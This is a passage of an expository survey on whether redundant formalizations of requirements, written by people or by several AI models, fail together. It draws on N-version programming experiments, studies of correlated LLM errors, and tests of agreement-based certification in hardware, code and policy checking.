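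The N-version experiments offer evidence from complete programs. Bishop reviewed the early ones and found that a significant proportion of faults were similar in several versions, and that the specification was the main cause of these similar faults. The table adds one later experiment, at UCLA.

| Experiment | Specifications | Programming languages | Versions | Faults from the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
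| KFK, reactor shutdown | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 of 104 in all, 10 of 18 after acceptance tests |
| Kelly and Avizienis (1983) | 3 | 1 | 18 | the main cause of similar faults |
| PODS, reactor shutdown | 2 | 2 | 3 | all 7 found by comparing the programs |
| UCLA, flight control | 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 shared faults, out of 93 faults in all |

In the experiment at KFK, a German nuclear research centre, the specification caused 12% of all faults but more than half of those that survived acceptance testing. Testing removed 84 of the 92 other faults but only two of the twelve caused by the specification. The testers had probably worked from that specification too. In ten cases, two of the three programs had the same fault.

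John Kelly and Algirdas Avizienis had programmers work from three specifications of one problem, each in a different notation, so that an unclear phrase in one would not necessarily affect those working from another. But one person wrote all three, so anything that person had misunderstood could appear in each. Bishop concludes from this experiment and PODS that relatively formal notations reduced the faults caused by gaps and ambiguities, but that the benefit of having several specifications was less obvious. Formalizing requirements has the same benefit for programmers who later work from the result, but not for the formalizer, who still has to start from prose.

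In the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor protection program. The programming was very good, and every fault the researchers found by running the three programs against one another came from an omission or an ambiguity in the requirements. Five faults were each in only one program, where the programmers had interpreted the text differently from the other teams, and two were each in two programs. Comparing all three programs exposes both kinds of fault. With only two of the teams, each shared fault would have had a one-in-three chance of being in both programs and going unnoticed.

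Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, recommends rules that isolate teams from one another to make their work as independent as possible. The PODS teams were in three countries, and two of them still made the same mistake twice.

A follow-up project, STEM, measured how strongly such faults were linked. The researchers rebuilt early versions of the PODS programs so that they could switch each fault on separately. For every pair of faults, they divided the rate at which both caused a failure on the same input by the rate expected if the faults were independent. Most pairs with high ratios involved the known shared faults from the requirements specification.

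STEM also found a fault shared by the final PODS programs, which had passed all their tests and which the researchers had treated as perfect. The fault appeared when these programs were compared with the newly corrected ones, and it came from an incorrect acceptance test. A test is itself a small formalization of the requirement, and every program had to conform to this one, so they all reproduced its mistake. The same could happen to formalizers who check their drafts against a common set of examples.

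The UCLA experiment suggests that careful procedures can prevent much of this shared misreading. One of its two shared faults came from an illegible passage, and the other came from a team's failure to act on a correction.

### When the text is not ambiguous

The sentences about hallways, alarms and balances all have more than one defensible meaning. Comparing formalizations can expose the ambiguity if someone picks a different meaning. Other requirements have only one meaning, and it is not the intended one. Suppose the person writing the valve requirement wants the valve to open at 10 bar but types 100. Every faithful formalization will contain 100, so comparing them cannot reveal the error. The two AI models that took the arbiter's "shift the priority by one position" literally were arguably in this situation.

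An unfaithful translation might reveal a defect in the text. An engineer who knows that the vessel bursts at 20 bar may write 10 without thinking, instead of the figure in the text, and the check will then fail. The Tamagotchi researchers had a category for cases where a team used background knowledge to correct a defect it had never reported. The same habit leads to misreadings when the background knowledge is wrong, so a project can hardly tell its formalizers to ignore the text. Bishop warns that relying too much on separately written programs may bring "high conformity to the wrong specification". He suggests using diversity at a higher level, such as a second protective system that works on a different principle. For the vessel, this could be a disc that bursts at a set pressure, and someone would have to choose that pressure separately.

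Clear and correct text can also fail if most people misunderstand it. Berry and colleagues give the sentence "I only saw one movie today". By the strict rules of English, the speaker saw the film but did not hear it. Nearly everyone takes it to mean that the speaker saw just one film. A writer and a reader understand each other if both know the rule or if neither does, because people who don't know it make the same mistake in writing as in reading. They misunderstand each other when only one of them knows it. If a careful author writes "the controller shall only record failed commands", meaning that it must record them and not retry them, several formalizers may agree that it must record no other commands. Adding more formalizers like them will seldom change the result, but one who reads "only" as the author does will make the check fail.

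## Whether programs and answers from different AI models fail together

A project can now use a second AI model as its second formalizer, instead of a second person, at little cost. This helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from programs and from questions with known answers, and only part of it applies to formalizations.

### The launch interceptor, written by coding agents

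In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and revise programs on their own. They ran 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, which gave 69 configurations. The agents worked from the original specification, with 15 examples of inputs and outputs.

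Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance test of 200 inputs. Only four of the others failed because of wrong answers, and the rest crashed or were never usable. The 48 programs then ran on a million random inputs, and 27 of them never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Chance can't explain the difference (z = 29.2).

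The ratio of 429 to 115 understates how similar the failures were, because one program accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. That program failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined. A better measure is the number of pairs of programs that failed on exactly the same inputs. There were 121 such pairs, of which 87 were from different agent systems and 81 were in different languages.

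The published totals fit a pattern in which sixteen programs failed on the same 419 inputs and no others, two more failed on those 419 and on further inputs (one of these two is the program with 10,469 failures), and a separate pair failed together on another ten. This pattern gives the 121 identical pairs and the 429 inputs. It also predicts that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three would never fail in a majority vote, the same number that Ron and colleagues report.

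This result is worse for comparison than the 1986 one, in which no two faulty programs failed equally often. Among the 48 programs, 351 pairs contain two programs that never failed, and 121 contain two that failed on the same inputs. If the programs in each of those 121 pairs also got the same results wrong, both programs are faulty in about 26% of the pairs that agree on all million inputs. A solver might still find inputs, missed by random testing, on which some of these faulty pairs differ.

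Almost all the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), a circle of radius 1 is large enough, but the circumcircle has a radius of about 5, so a program with this mistake will report that the points don't fit in a circle of radius 1 when they do.

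Fewer failures came from a rule about angles. The specification doesn't settle whether to compare the angle at a point or the angle on its other side. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it does when the program compares numbers at limited precision.

Ron and colleagues write that most of the errors come from weaknesses in the specification. Their analysis supports this only for the angle rule. The Rust programs went wrong only on the two circle conditions, yet they failed together on 419 inputs. The circle mistake evidently explains those 419, and the angle rule explains at most the other ten. The question of whether points fit inside a circle does not seem ambiguous, so a clearer specification would have prevented few of these failures unless it had warned the agents about this particular mistake.

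Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. Much of that improvement came from outvoting the one very bad program. Without it, 17 programs still share the 419 failing inputs, and the averages are about 173 for a single program and 123 for a majority of three. The choice of agent also mattered, since none of the 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance test ever failed, while every other agent system produced some faulty programs.

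### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

One specification can't show how common such shared mistakes are. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems, leaving out those that nearly every model solved or failed. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages from three prompt styles: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and one for an unconventional solution. They wrote five programs for each combination. The researchers then discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, as a project would drop a version that plainly didn't work.

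The remaining programs were completely correct 88% of the time on average, and a majority vote of five was correct 91% of the time. Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much voting would have helped if the programs had failed independently. The actual votes achieved 43% of that gain with three programs and 44% with five, so a vote of five would have been correct roughly 95% of the time if failures had been independent.

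The table shows the share of the possible gain that voting achieved when all the programs in a group had something in common and when they did not.

| What the programs have in common | Three programs, same | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, same | Five programs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% | 42% | 44% |

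Using different models made the most difference, and changing the prompt hardly helped. All twelve models gained more from being combined with other models than with further copies of themselves. Some combinations did much better than average, and GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 69% of the possible gain with five programs. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which was correct 98% of the time, compared with 97% for the best pair.

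The calculation treats all tests of the same problem as equally hard. By Eckhardt and Lee's argument, unequal difficulty would make programs fail together even if the models had nothing in common, so it may explain part of the missing gain. It is unlikely to explain the gap between groups from one model and groups from several, because both were run on the same tests.

The researchers also examined about 650 faulty programs to find their errors. One problem asked which values on a grid were connected. The 34 faulty programs failed on 16 different sets of tests, but most shared the error of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring its layout. This is discouraging for anyone hoping for independent reasoning, but less so for anyone comparing formalizations, because two programs that fail on different inputs are not equivalent, so a solver would tell them apart even if both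 were based on the same mistaken idea.

The most relevant figure for comparing formalizations is how often both members of a pair fail. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) measured this for three contest problems in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*. They paired programs written by 14 models with each other and with programs that people had submitted before AI coding became common. Pairing could improve reliability, especially when the two programs came from different sources, but the benefit depended on the programming language and the settings used to generate the code.

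### The same wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions show directly how often models make the same error, which is what a false agreement requires.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions on one public leaderboard, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

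Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. A shared base architecture added another 8 points on the second. On the first leaderboard, agreement on errors also rose by about 5 points for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy.

Nogueira and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their stronger models failed on more distinctive sets of tests. The two results may be compatible. Stronger models avoid the simple errors that weaker ones share, so their failures look different from those of weaker models. The multiple-choice questions they still get wrong may be those with an especially tempting wrong option. Either way, better models will make fewer errors, but there is little reason to expect the remaining ones to be independent.

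*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question about Colombian law wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%. Someone who investigated every disagreement among the models could therefore have missed an error on at most 1.6% of the questions, though they would have had to settle a great many disagreements.

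Repeated runs of one model offer weaker protection. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed work by 53 graduate students who had each asked models difficult questions 50 times. On graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs agreed in 77% of cases, and the answer they agreed on was wrong 48% of the time. Runs of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often and were right slightly more often.

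Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of these questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15, and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those (67%). Chance would have produced 31%, given how often each model chose each letter. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could be chance. The samples are small, but the results are in the same direction as those of Kim and colleagues' much larger comparison.

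### Judging what a sentence implies

Of these studies, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) is the closest to formalization because its models had to interpret sentences. Kohli gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already answered each question, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

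If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. Here r was 0.39, so the nine models' votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would not help much, because the formula cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2.6. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges of the same accuracy.

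Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the possible answers and adding randomness to the models' outputs all left the figure at about 2.2 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. The average correlation was only slightly higher for two models from the same company (about 0.44) than for two from different companies (0.39), and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies.

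In about half of the errors that all nine models shared, the models reported a contradiction where most people saw none. The models seem to count more things as contradictions than ordinary readers do, so these errors look more like a shared misreading than a shared slip.

Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as panels of AI models, with ten people equivalent to four to six independent votes. The estimate may be too favorable to people because it draws each person's answer at random from all the answers to a question, which removes any tendency for two particular people to make the same mistakes. The same people also supplied the answers that counted as correct.

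### Choosing models from different families

Even when models from different families have less correlated errors, the benefit can be small. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true. They read each model's judgment from its internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true claims from false ones. With one kind of probe, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%, compared with 9.8% within a family). With another kind of probe, the correlation was 0.42 within a family and 0.35 across families, but the share of false claims that both accepted was higher across families (8.9%, compared with 8.4%).

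The correlation formula explains why so little changed. Its first term, p₁p₂, depends only on how often each model is wrong. The researchers also compared only the three larger families, because the other two had just one rather weak model each, which distorted the results. With the first kind of probe, the models in these three families were wrong on about 21% of false claims, so p₁p₂ was about 5% both within and across families. The lower correlation across families reduced the second term from 4.9% to 3.8%, an improvement of about one point, but particular pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A project team would learn more by testing a pair on requirements whose intent it knows than by checking which companies made the models.

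Selecting models by how they behave may work better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* reports on groups of models chosen by an estimate of how different the processes behind their answers were. These groups gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten sets of questions. The biggest change was on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where for every hundred questions the chosen groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers and 1.2 fewer right ones, and left 5.5 more unanswered. That trade may not suit a system that has to act, but it probably suits a project comparing formalizations, which can take an unanswered question to the requirement's author.

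Correlations between pairs also don't determine how often a larger group fails together. Suppose two formalizers are each wrong half the time, independently of each other. If a third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, all three are wrong together a quarter of the time. If the third is instead wrong exactly when one of the first two is wrong and the other is right, the three are never all wrong together. Every pair is independent in both cases, so pairwise correlations can't distinguish the two groups.

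*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this. In one test it reports, all 67 language models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model that used the correlations between all pairs predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3%. A project with three or more formalizers therefore needs to count the cases in which all of them are wrong.

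### Why models share errors

Researchers usually mention three reasons why different models fail together: the models learn from much the same data, some models derive from others, and some tasks are hard for every model.

The data explanation is plausible but largely untested. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models can reproduce factual errors from their training text, and that later training removes some common misconceptions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It suggests overlapping data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as reasons, but doesn't test any of them. The correlations are less striking than they look because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. An event that nobody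 could have predicted therefore gives them all a large error in the same direction.

None of these studies properly tested whether shared training data causes shared mistakes, which would mean training otherwise identical models on different data and comparing their errors. Nogueira and colleagues do give reasons to doubt that models simply recalled solutions to old contest problems. If models had recalled them, the strongest models' failures should have been the most correlated, but they were the least correlated. This doesn't rule out that models learned the same bad habit from the same data, such as using the circumcircle whenever a problem mentions three points and a circle.

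There is better evidence that derived models share errors. On one of Kim and colleagues' leaderboards, two versions of Meta's Llama, one probably built on the other, chose the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Models from different companies can also share errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Derivation can't explain all of this agreement, because nearly all pairs chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, including pairs with different companies and architectures.

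Difficulty is harder to separate from the other two. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors concentrate on claims that are hard for every model, which would explain why changing model families helps so little, but they didn't test this. Kohli did, grouping sentence pairs by how much people disagreed about them. On the main set of sentences, this grouping explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Finer groups explained between 13% and 34%, depending on the set. But human disagreement measures difficulty for people. A pair that people find easy may still be hard for every model, and Kohli's method would count the resulting errors as unexplained.

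The specification could be a fourth cause. According to Shape of Code, people often blame shared mistakes on the shared specification, but there are no known published studies of the question. Kelly and Avizienis came close to such a study by using three specifications of one problem, but one person wrote all three. Ron and colleagues gave every agent the same specification, so their experiment can't show what would have happened with a different one.

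### What carries over to formalizations

Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate how often models would make the same mistake in a formula. A question with four options has only three wrong answers, so two models that each pick a wrong answer at random will match a third of the time. On a true-or-false claim, two wrong answers always match. Test writers also choose wrong options that are tempting, which draws models to the same ones. A formalizer has no list of options to choose from, so two formalizers are unlikely to make the same mistake, though a requirement with only a few plausible readings is closer to multiple choice.

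When models choose the same option, they may be agreeing on its letter more than on its content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer kept the same content on only 35% of the questions, and both GPT-4.1 models avoided the letter D regardless of where the correct answer was. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors was a preference for certain letters, though this depended mainly on one small model. This problem doesn't apply to formalizations, which have no lettered options, or to Kohli's results, because the models answered in words and reversing the order of the words changed nothing.

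In another respect, multiple choice makes models look too good. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. With the options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without them, all the models got the same ten questions (12.7%) wrong. When dozens of models choose among four options, one of them will probably pick the right answer by luck, but luck will rarely produce a correct formula. However, Chen counted any wrong answer, whether or not the models gave the same one. If their wrong answers differed, comparing them would still have revealed a problem on those ten questions.

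Programs are more like formalizations than multiple-choice answers are, because the writer has to produce all of it. But in these studies, as in the 1986 experiment, researchers scored the programs against a reference program, so they couldn't detect errors in the requirement text itself.

Nogueira and colleagues argue that programs for real systems should share even more failures than programs for contest problems, which are short, clear and have one correct behaviour. This doesn't follow for a method that looks for disagreement, because an unclear sentence can lead two models to different readings as well as to the same wrong one. Contest problems can't show which happens more often, because their writers have already removed most of the ambiguity.

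## What happened when AI models formalized the same requirement separately

Researchers first used agreement between AI formalizations to choose among them, not to decide whether to trust the one chosen. In 2024, Li and colleagues had language models write ten formalizations of each of several hundred mathematics problems. A prover grouped the equivalent ones, and the method chose from the largest group. With GPT-4, the choice was correct for 42.0% of one set of problems and 41.1% of another, compared with 37.5% and 32.9% when the model ranked its own attempts.

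A larger gain was possible. The share of problems with at least one correct formalization among GPT-4's ten attempts was 19.5 to 26.5 percentage points higher than the share that a single attempt got right. On the hardest problems in the first set, choosing from the largest group did not help (24.3% correct either way). The most common meaning is probably wrong more often on such problems. The prover can also fail to group formalizations that mean the same thing, and in one case it could not match two formulas that differed only in spacing.

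The results were also hard to score. A human grader accepted one formalization but overlooked an equivalent one. In the reference reading for an Olympiad problem, the assumption that a function is never zero contradicted the conclusion that its value at 0 is 0.

### Four hardware designs

Shashank's November 2026 hardware study tests the method more directly by measuring how often two formalizers are right when they agree. It used four designs: a queue, an arbiter, a bridge that turns commands into bus transfers, and a hub with two ports. Their specifications were 45 to 86 lines long, and Shashank planted 13 defects in them, including contradictions and ambiguous sentences. For each design, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 separately formalized the requirements, with different instructions about style.

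All 98 formalizations passed the automatic checks for form, but only 44 (45%) were equivalent to the reference reading. The others differed in timing, conditions, or how they resolved a contradiction. When Shashank compared the two formalizers, they disagreed on 45 requirements and agreed on 11. Nine of the agreements were right and two were wrong.

Shashank reports that all 45 disagreements were real errors and calls disagreement a reliable signal. If a "real error" means that at least one of the two formalizations differs from the reference reading, the result had to be 45 out of 45, however good or bad the formalizers were. Two formalizations that both match the reference also match each other, so if two disagree, at least one must be wrong. The study doesn't report how many of the 45 disagreements included a correct formalization, which would be more useful to know.

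The 11 agreements are the cases that test for shared misunderstandings, but there are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. Two of the 11 were wrong (18%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52%.

A rough calculation suggests that when both formalizers got a requirement wrong, they usually got it wrong in different ways. If 45% of formalizations match the reference and both formalizers match it on 9 of the 56 requirements, then both are wrong on about 15, and they gave the same wrong meaning on only two of those. The calculation is rough because the 45% comes from a slightly different comparison, which used the reference reading's assumptions in place of each formalizer's own. Still, two in 15 is far below the rate at which models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions.

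### The arbiter

Both wrong agreements came from one sentence in the arbiter's specification, which both formalizers took literally as an instruction to "shift the priority by one position". Suppose the four units are numbered 0 to 3, and units 2 and 3 constantly request the shared resource. Under true round robin, a unit that has just had a turn goes to the back of the line, so units 2 and 3 alternate. Under the literal reading, the priority cycles through positions 0 to 3 regardless of which unit had the last turn, and the resource goes to the first waiting unit at or after the current position. Unit 2 gets the resource at positions 0, 1 and 2, and unit 3 gets it only at position 3, so unit 2 gets three of every four turns.

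An equivalence check could not reveal this error, but the error did not lead to a false certificate, which is a certificate that a design meets a requirement it violates. The attempted proof failed because a correct arbiter does not satisfy the literal reading. If the arbiter's designer had misread the sentence in the same way, the proof could have succeeded.

The protocol also kept the requirement open because an AI model had flagged its wording as ambiguous while preparing the list of requirements. This protection is weaker than it sounds, because the models flagged between 73% and 95% of the requirements they listed for each design and would probably have flagged this one whether or not they detected the problem.

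Another copy of Sonnet seems to have understood the same sentence when its task was to design an arbiter from the specification. The only fault that Shashank reports in the design concerns its behaviour during a reset. The misreading may have come partly from the task of formalizing, because a designer may fall back on the standard round-robin circuit while a formalizer tries to stay close to the words.

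### How much agreement to require

Shashank compared five rules for accepting a requirement without human review. A good rule should accept many of the 104 formalizations when the design is correct and certify none of the 244 violations when the design is faulty. All five rules require a proof that the design satisfies the formalization.

| What the rule requires | Accepted on correct designs (of 104) | False certificates on faulty designs (of 244) |
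|---|---|---|
| Proof of one formalization | 92 | 56 |
| Proof of both formalizations, without comparing them | 77 | 10 |
| Equivalence given a minimal set of other requirements, with proof of that set | 64 | 5 |
| Equivalence given all other requirements, with proof of them under both readings | 31 | 0 |
| Strict equivalence | 7 | 0 |

Requiring the design to satisfy both formalizations produced the largest improvement, reducing false certificates from 56 to 10. A design that violates a requirement cannot satisfy a correct formalization of it, so one correct formalization is enough to prevent a false certificate. Both formalizations must therefore have been wrong in the remaining ten cases. A project that already has a design can get much of the benefit from this test alone, without checking whether the formalizations are equivalent.

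Comparison removed some or all of the remaining false certificates, but it also greatly reduced correct acceptances. The rule with a minimal context still gave five false certificates, and in four of them both formalizers were wrong.

The two zeros in the table are encouraging but limited evidence, because a rule that accepts very little has few chances to be wrong. Strict equivalence accepted only seven formalizations. The rule that used all other requirements as context accepted 24 more, all for the bridge. The bridge was the only one of the four designs whose correct version provably met all its requirements under both formalizers' readings.

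The 56 false certificates from single formalizations are also unevenly spread. One of the eight formalizers, which worked on the queue, accounts for 30 of them, probably because it assumed that the producer never pushes into a full queue. Without that formalizer, the rate of false certificates falls from 23% to 14%.

Shashank planted 161 single faults, such as a dropped condition, in the reference readings. The protocol's checks together flagged all of them, including the 71 that would have led to a false certificate. But two ordinary formalizers disagreed on 45 of 56 requirements, so a comparison would probably have flagged many of these formalizations even without a planted fault.

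### Ten programming tasks

Shashank also wrote prompts for ten small programs. Each prompt contained two rules that could conflict, and the ten prompts together had 23 planted ambiguities. Two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 formalized each prompt separately. Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 each wrote a program for every prompt, along with tests for that program.

Every program passed its own tests but violated at least one requirement. A violation was unavoidable because no program can satisfy a prompt that contradicts itself, so the violations don't show how often the models misread their instructions.

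In nine of the ten tasks, all three models resolved the contradiction in the same way. One prompt required the program to keep trying a payment until it succeeded, but to make at most three attempts. All three programs stopped after three attempts and behaved identically in 50,000 simulated runs. Another prompt required the last four digits of a card number to stay visible, but never more than a quarter of the digits. For a twelve-digit card number, all three programs showed three digits. These choices are sensible, but three matching programs did not mean that the prompt was consistent.

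The models' written summaries mentioned the conflict in 25 of 30 cases, which a comparison of the programs alone would not have shown.

The models resolved the conflict differently only in the task about pricing an online order. Shipping was free from $50, and adding an item was never supposed to lower the total. These rules conflicted because an order of $49.99 cost $54.98 with shipping, while an order of $50 cost $50. The programs also differed on whether the $50 minimum applied to the price before or after discounts. Both formalizers, which were copies of Opus, used the price before discounts, but the copy of Opus that wrote a program used the price after them. Two formalizers can evidently agree on a reading that the same model does not choose when it writes code.

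For these tasks, the protocol certified a requirement for one program at a time, if the program met both formalizations on every input tested, the formalizations were equivalent given the other requirements, and nothing had marked the requirement as conflicting or ambiguous. It issued 90 certificates, and 87 were right. The three programs usually received certificates for the same requirements, so the 90 certificates cover only about 30 requirements. The three false certificates all came from the gift-card task and had the same cause.

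### The gift card

The gift card could hold at most $500, and a load of $100 or more earned a $5 bonus. The program had to raise an error "for a load that would take it over" the cap. The prompt did not specify whether the bonus counted as part of the load.

Suppose a customer loads $495.01 onto an empty card.

| | Bonus does not count | Bonus counts |
|---|---|---|
| Amount to compare with the cap | $495.01 | $500.01 |
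| Required response | accept the load | refuse the load |
| Balance afterwards | $500.01 | $0 |

If the bonus doesn't count, the program has to accept the load, and the bonus then pushes the balance one cent over the cap. The prompt contradicts itself under this reading, which is the more literal one and the one Shashank used as the reference. Both formalizers and all three programs counted the bonus, which removes the contradiction.

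The question affected both the cap requirement and the load requirement. The protocol kept the cap requirement open because a model had flagged its wording as ambiguous. No model had flagged the load requirement, although its meaning depended on the same question. Its two formalizations were equivalent and all three programs satisfied them, so the protocol certified the requirement three times. Under the reference reading, each program wrongly refuses the $495.01 load.

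A further analysis proved that the three programs satisfied both formalizers' versions of every gift-card requirement, for call sequences of any length. This extra verification did not help, because the formalizations still differed from the reference.

The formalizers' choice is easy to defend. A careful person might also choose the only one of the two readings that a program can fully obey. A real shop is unlikely to want rules that contradict each other, so the reference reading may not be what any author would have meant. Someone should still have asked which reading was intended, because a shop that wanted to accept the load and reduce the bonus would have received a certified program that turned the customer away.

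Telling formalizers to read more literally would have produced the reference reading for the gift card, but not for the arbiter, where the literal reading was the mistake. Shashank later removed the three false certificates by adding a formalizer instructed to take the reading that no other formalizer had chosen.

### Saving a file

In a third task, both formalizations required too little. The program had to save a file safely by writing a temporary copy and then moving it into place. The prompt included a rule about `os.fsync`, a Python function that makes the operating system write a file's data to the disk. Python first keeps written data in its own buffer, and a separate step called flushing passes the data to the operating system. If a program calls `os.fsync` without flushing first, some data may not have reached the operating system, and a power failure soon afterwards could leave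 the saved file incomplete.

The reference reading of the rule required the flush, but both formalizers decided that the rule did not require it, and an example in the prompt supported them. One of Shashank's planted bugs left out the flush. It still satisfied every requirement as both formalizers had written it, and it passed all the tests the three models had written. The protocol issued no false certificate, because a model had flagged this phrase as ambiguous.

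The models' own programs evidently did flush, since the only requirement they violated was part of the planted conflict. As with the arbiter, models from one family built something correctly that they formalized incorrectly. A correct arbiter fails a formalization that requires the wrong behaviour, but a program that flushes also satisfies a rule that doesn't require flushing. Correct programs therefore can't expose a formalization that requires too little, which makes this kind of error harder to notice. On eight requirements in the code tasks, both formalizers allowed some behaviour that the reference reading forbids.

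### Policies that the experimenters did not write

All the models in these studies were versions of Claude, and Shashank wrote the requests and chose which defects to plant. Real requirements may contain subtler or fewer problems. Only instructions and separate workspaces kept the formalizers apart.

The reference readings are a more serious concern, because Shashank wrote them with a model from the same family as the formalizers. If that model misread a sentence in the same way as both formalizers, the study would count a false agreement as a correct one. The hardware study's count of two wrong agreements is therefore more likely too low than too high. Shashank checked that the hardware references fitted the correct designs and caught every planted fault, but a later analysis showed that the hub's reference left out a requirement.

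*Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) avoids some of these problems. The audit used five published access-control policies written by other people, each with a prose description and formal rules, so the researchers did not need to write a reference. One researcher and three Claude models separately read the prose and turned restrictions such as "only X may do Y" into formal clauses. A program then searched for requests that a clause would refuse but the policy's own rules allowed.

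At least two of the four writers formalized 27 of the restrictions, and for 15 of those (56%) every clause they wrote was wrong. Each writer got between 50% and 70% of their clauses for these 27 restrictions wrong. If errors at those rates were independent, all four writers would be wrong together about 13% of the time, and even the two least accurate writers only 46% of the time. The models made many of the same errors as the human writer, although only the human had seen the audit results.

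The usual cause was the word "only". One policy says "Only members of the sales department can send, view, or search invoices", while another rule in the same company's section lets auditors read invoices. The sales rule was meant to apply within its own subsection, but the writers' clauses applied it more widely and refused auditors' requests to read invoices. In 97% of wrongful refusals, the permission came from a different rule. The document contained these other rules, but the writers interpreted the one sentence without taking them into account.

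These failures are shared but not always identical, and Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati did not test the clauses for equivalence. For the invoice rule, two writers limited their clause to one company and the others did not. An equivalence check would have returned an example of this difference, in which someone at another company views an invoice. The policy's author could have correctly decided whether to allow that and still left the auditors unable to see invoices, because all the clauses agreed in denying them access.

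Comparison would have worked better for a rule about who may receive stock refill notifications. The human writer mistakenly applied the rule to every company. All three models wrote correct clauses that limited it to the right company, so comparing the human's clause with any of theirs would have revealed the mistake.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Automated Reasoning checks, the Amazon service that tests chatbot answers against company policies, also relies on agreement between translations. It translates the answer into the vocabulary of a formal policy that already exists, which is an easier task than formalizing a policy from the beginning. An and colleagues describe four steps:

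1. Several AI models, three in the tests, separately translate the question and answer into claims of the form "if P, then C".
2. For each claim, a solver counts how many of the translations imply it without making P impossible. The proportion that do is the claim's confidence score.
3. If the score is below a threshold, the system reports the translation as ambiguous and gives a case where two translations differ. By default, all three must support the claim.
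4. Otherwise, the solver checks whether the claim follows from the policy.

The second step only requires one translation to imply the other, not that the two be equivalent. Suppose one model translates an answer as "visitors with at least $50 may enter" and another as "visitors with at least $40 may enter". The $40 version implies the $50 version, so it counts as support for the $50 version, but not the reverse.

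An and colleagues tested the system three times on each of 563 question-and-answer pairs, for a total of 1,689 decisions. In 1,131 of these, the answer was correct and the system should have approved it.

| Translations that must agree | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redundancy (one translation) | 27 | 317 (28.0%) | 7.8% |
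| Two of three | 14 | 191 (16.9%) | 6.8% |
| All three | 10 | 169 (14.9%) | 5.6% |

Requiring all three translations to agree reduced wrong approvals by 63%, but it also reduced correct approvals by 47%. Much of the drop in wrong approvals came from approving less overall. If the system had used one translation and withdrawn approvals at random until 179 were left, about 14 of them would have been wrong. When all three had to agree, 10 of the 179 approvals were wrong.

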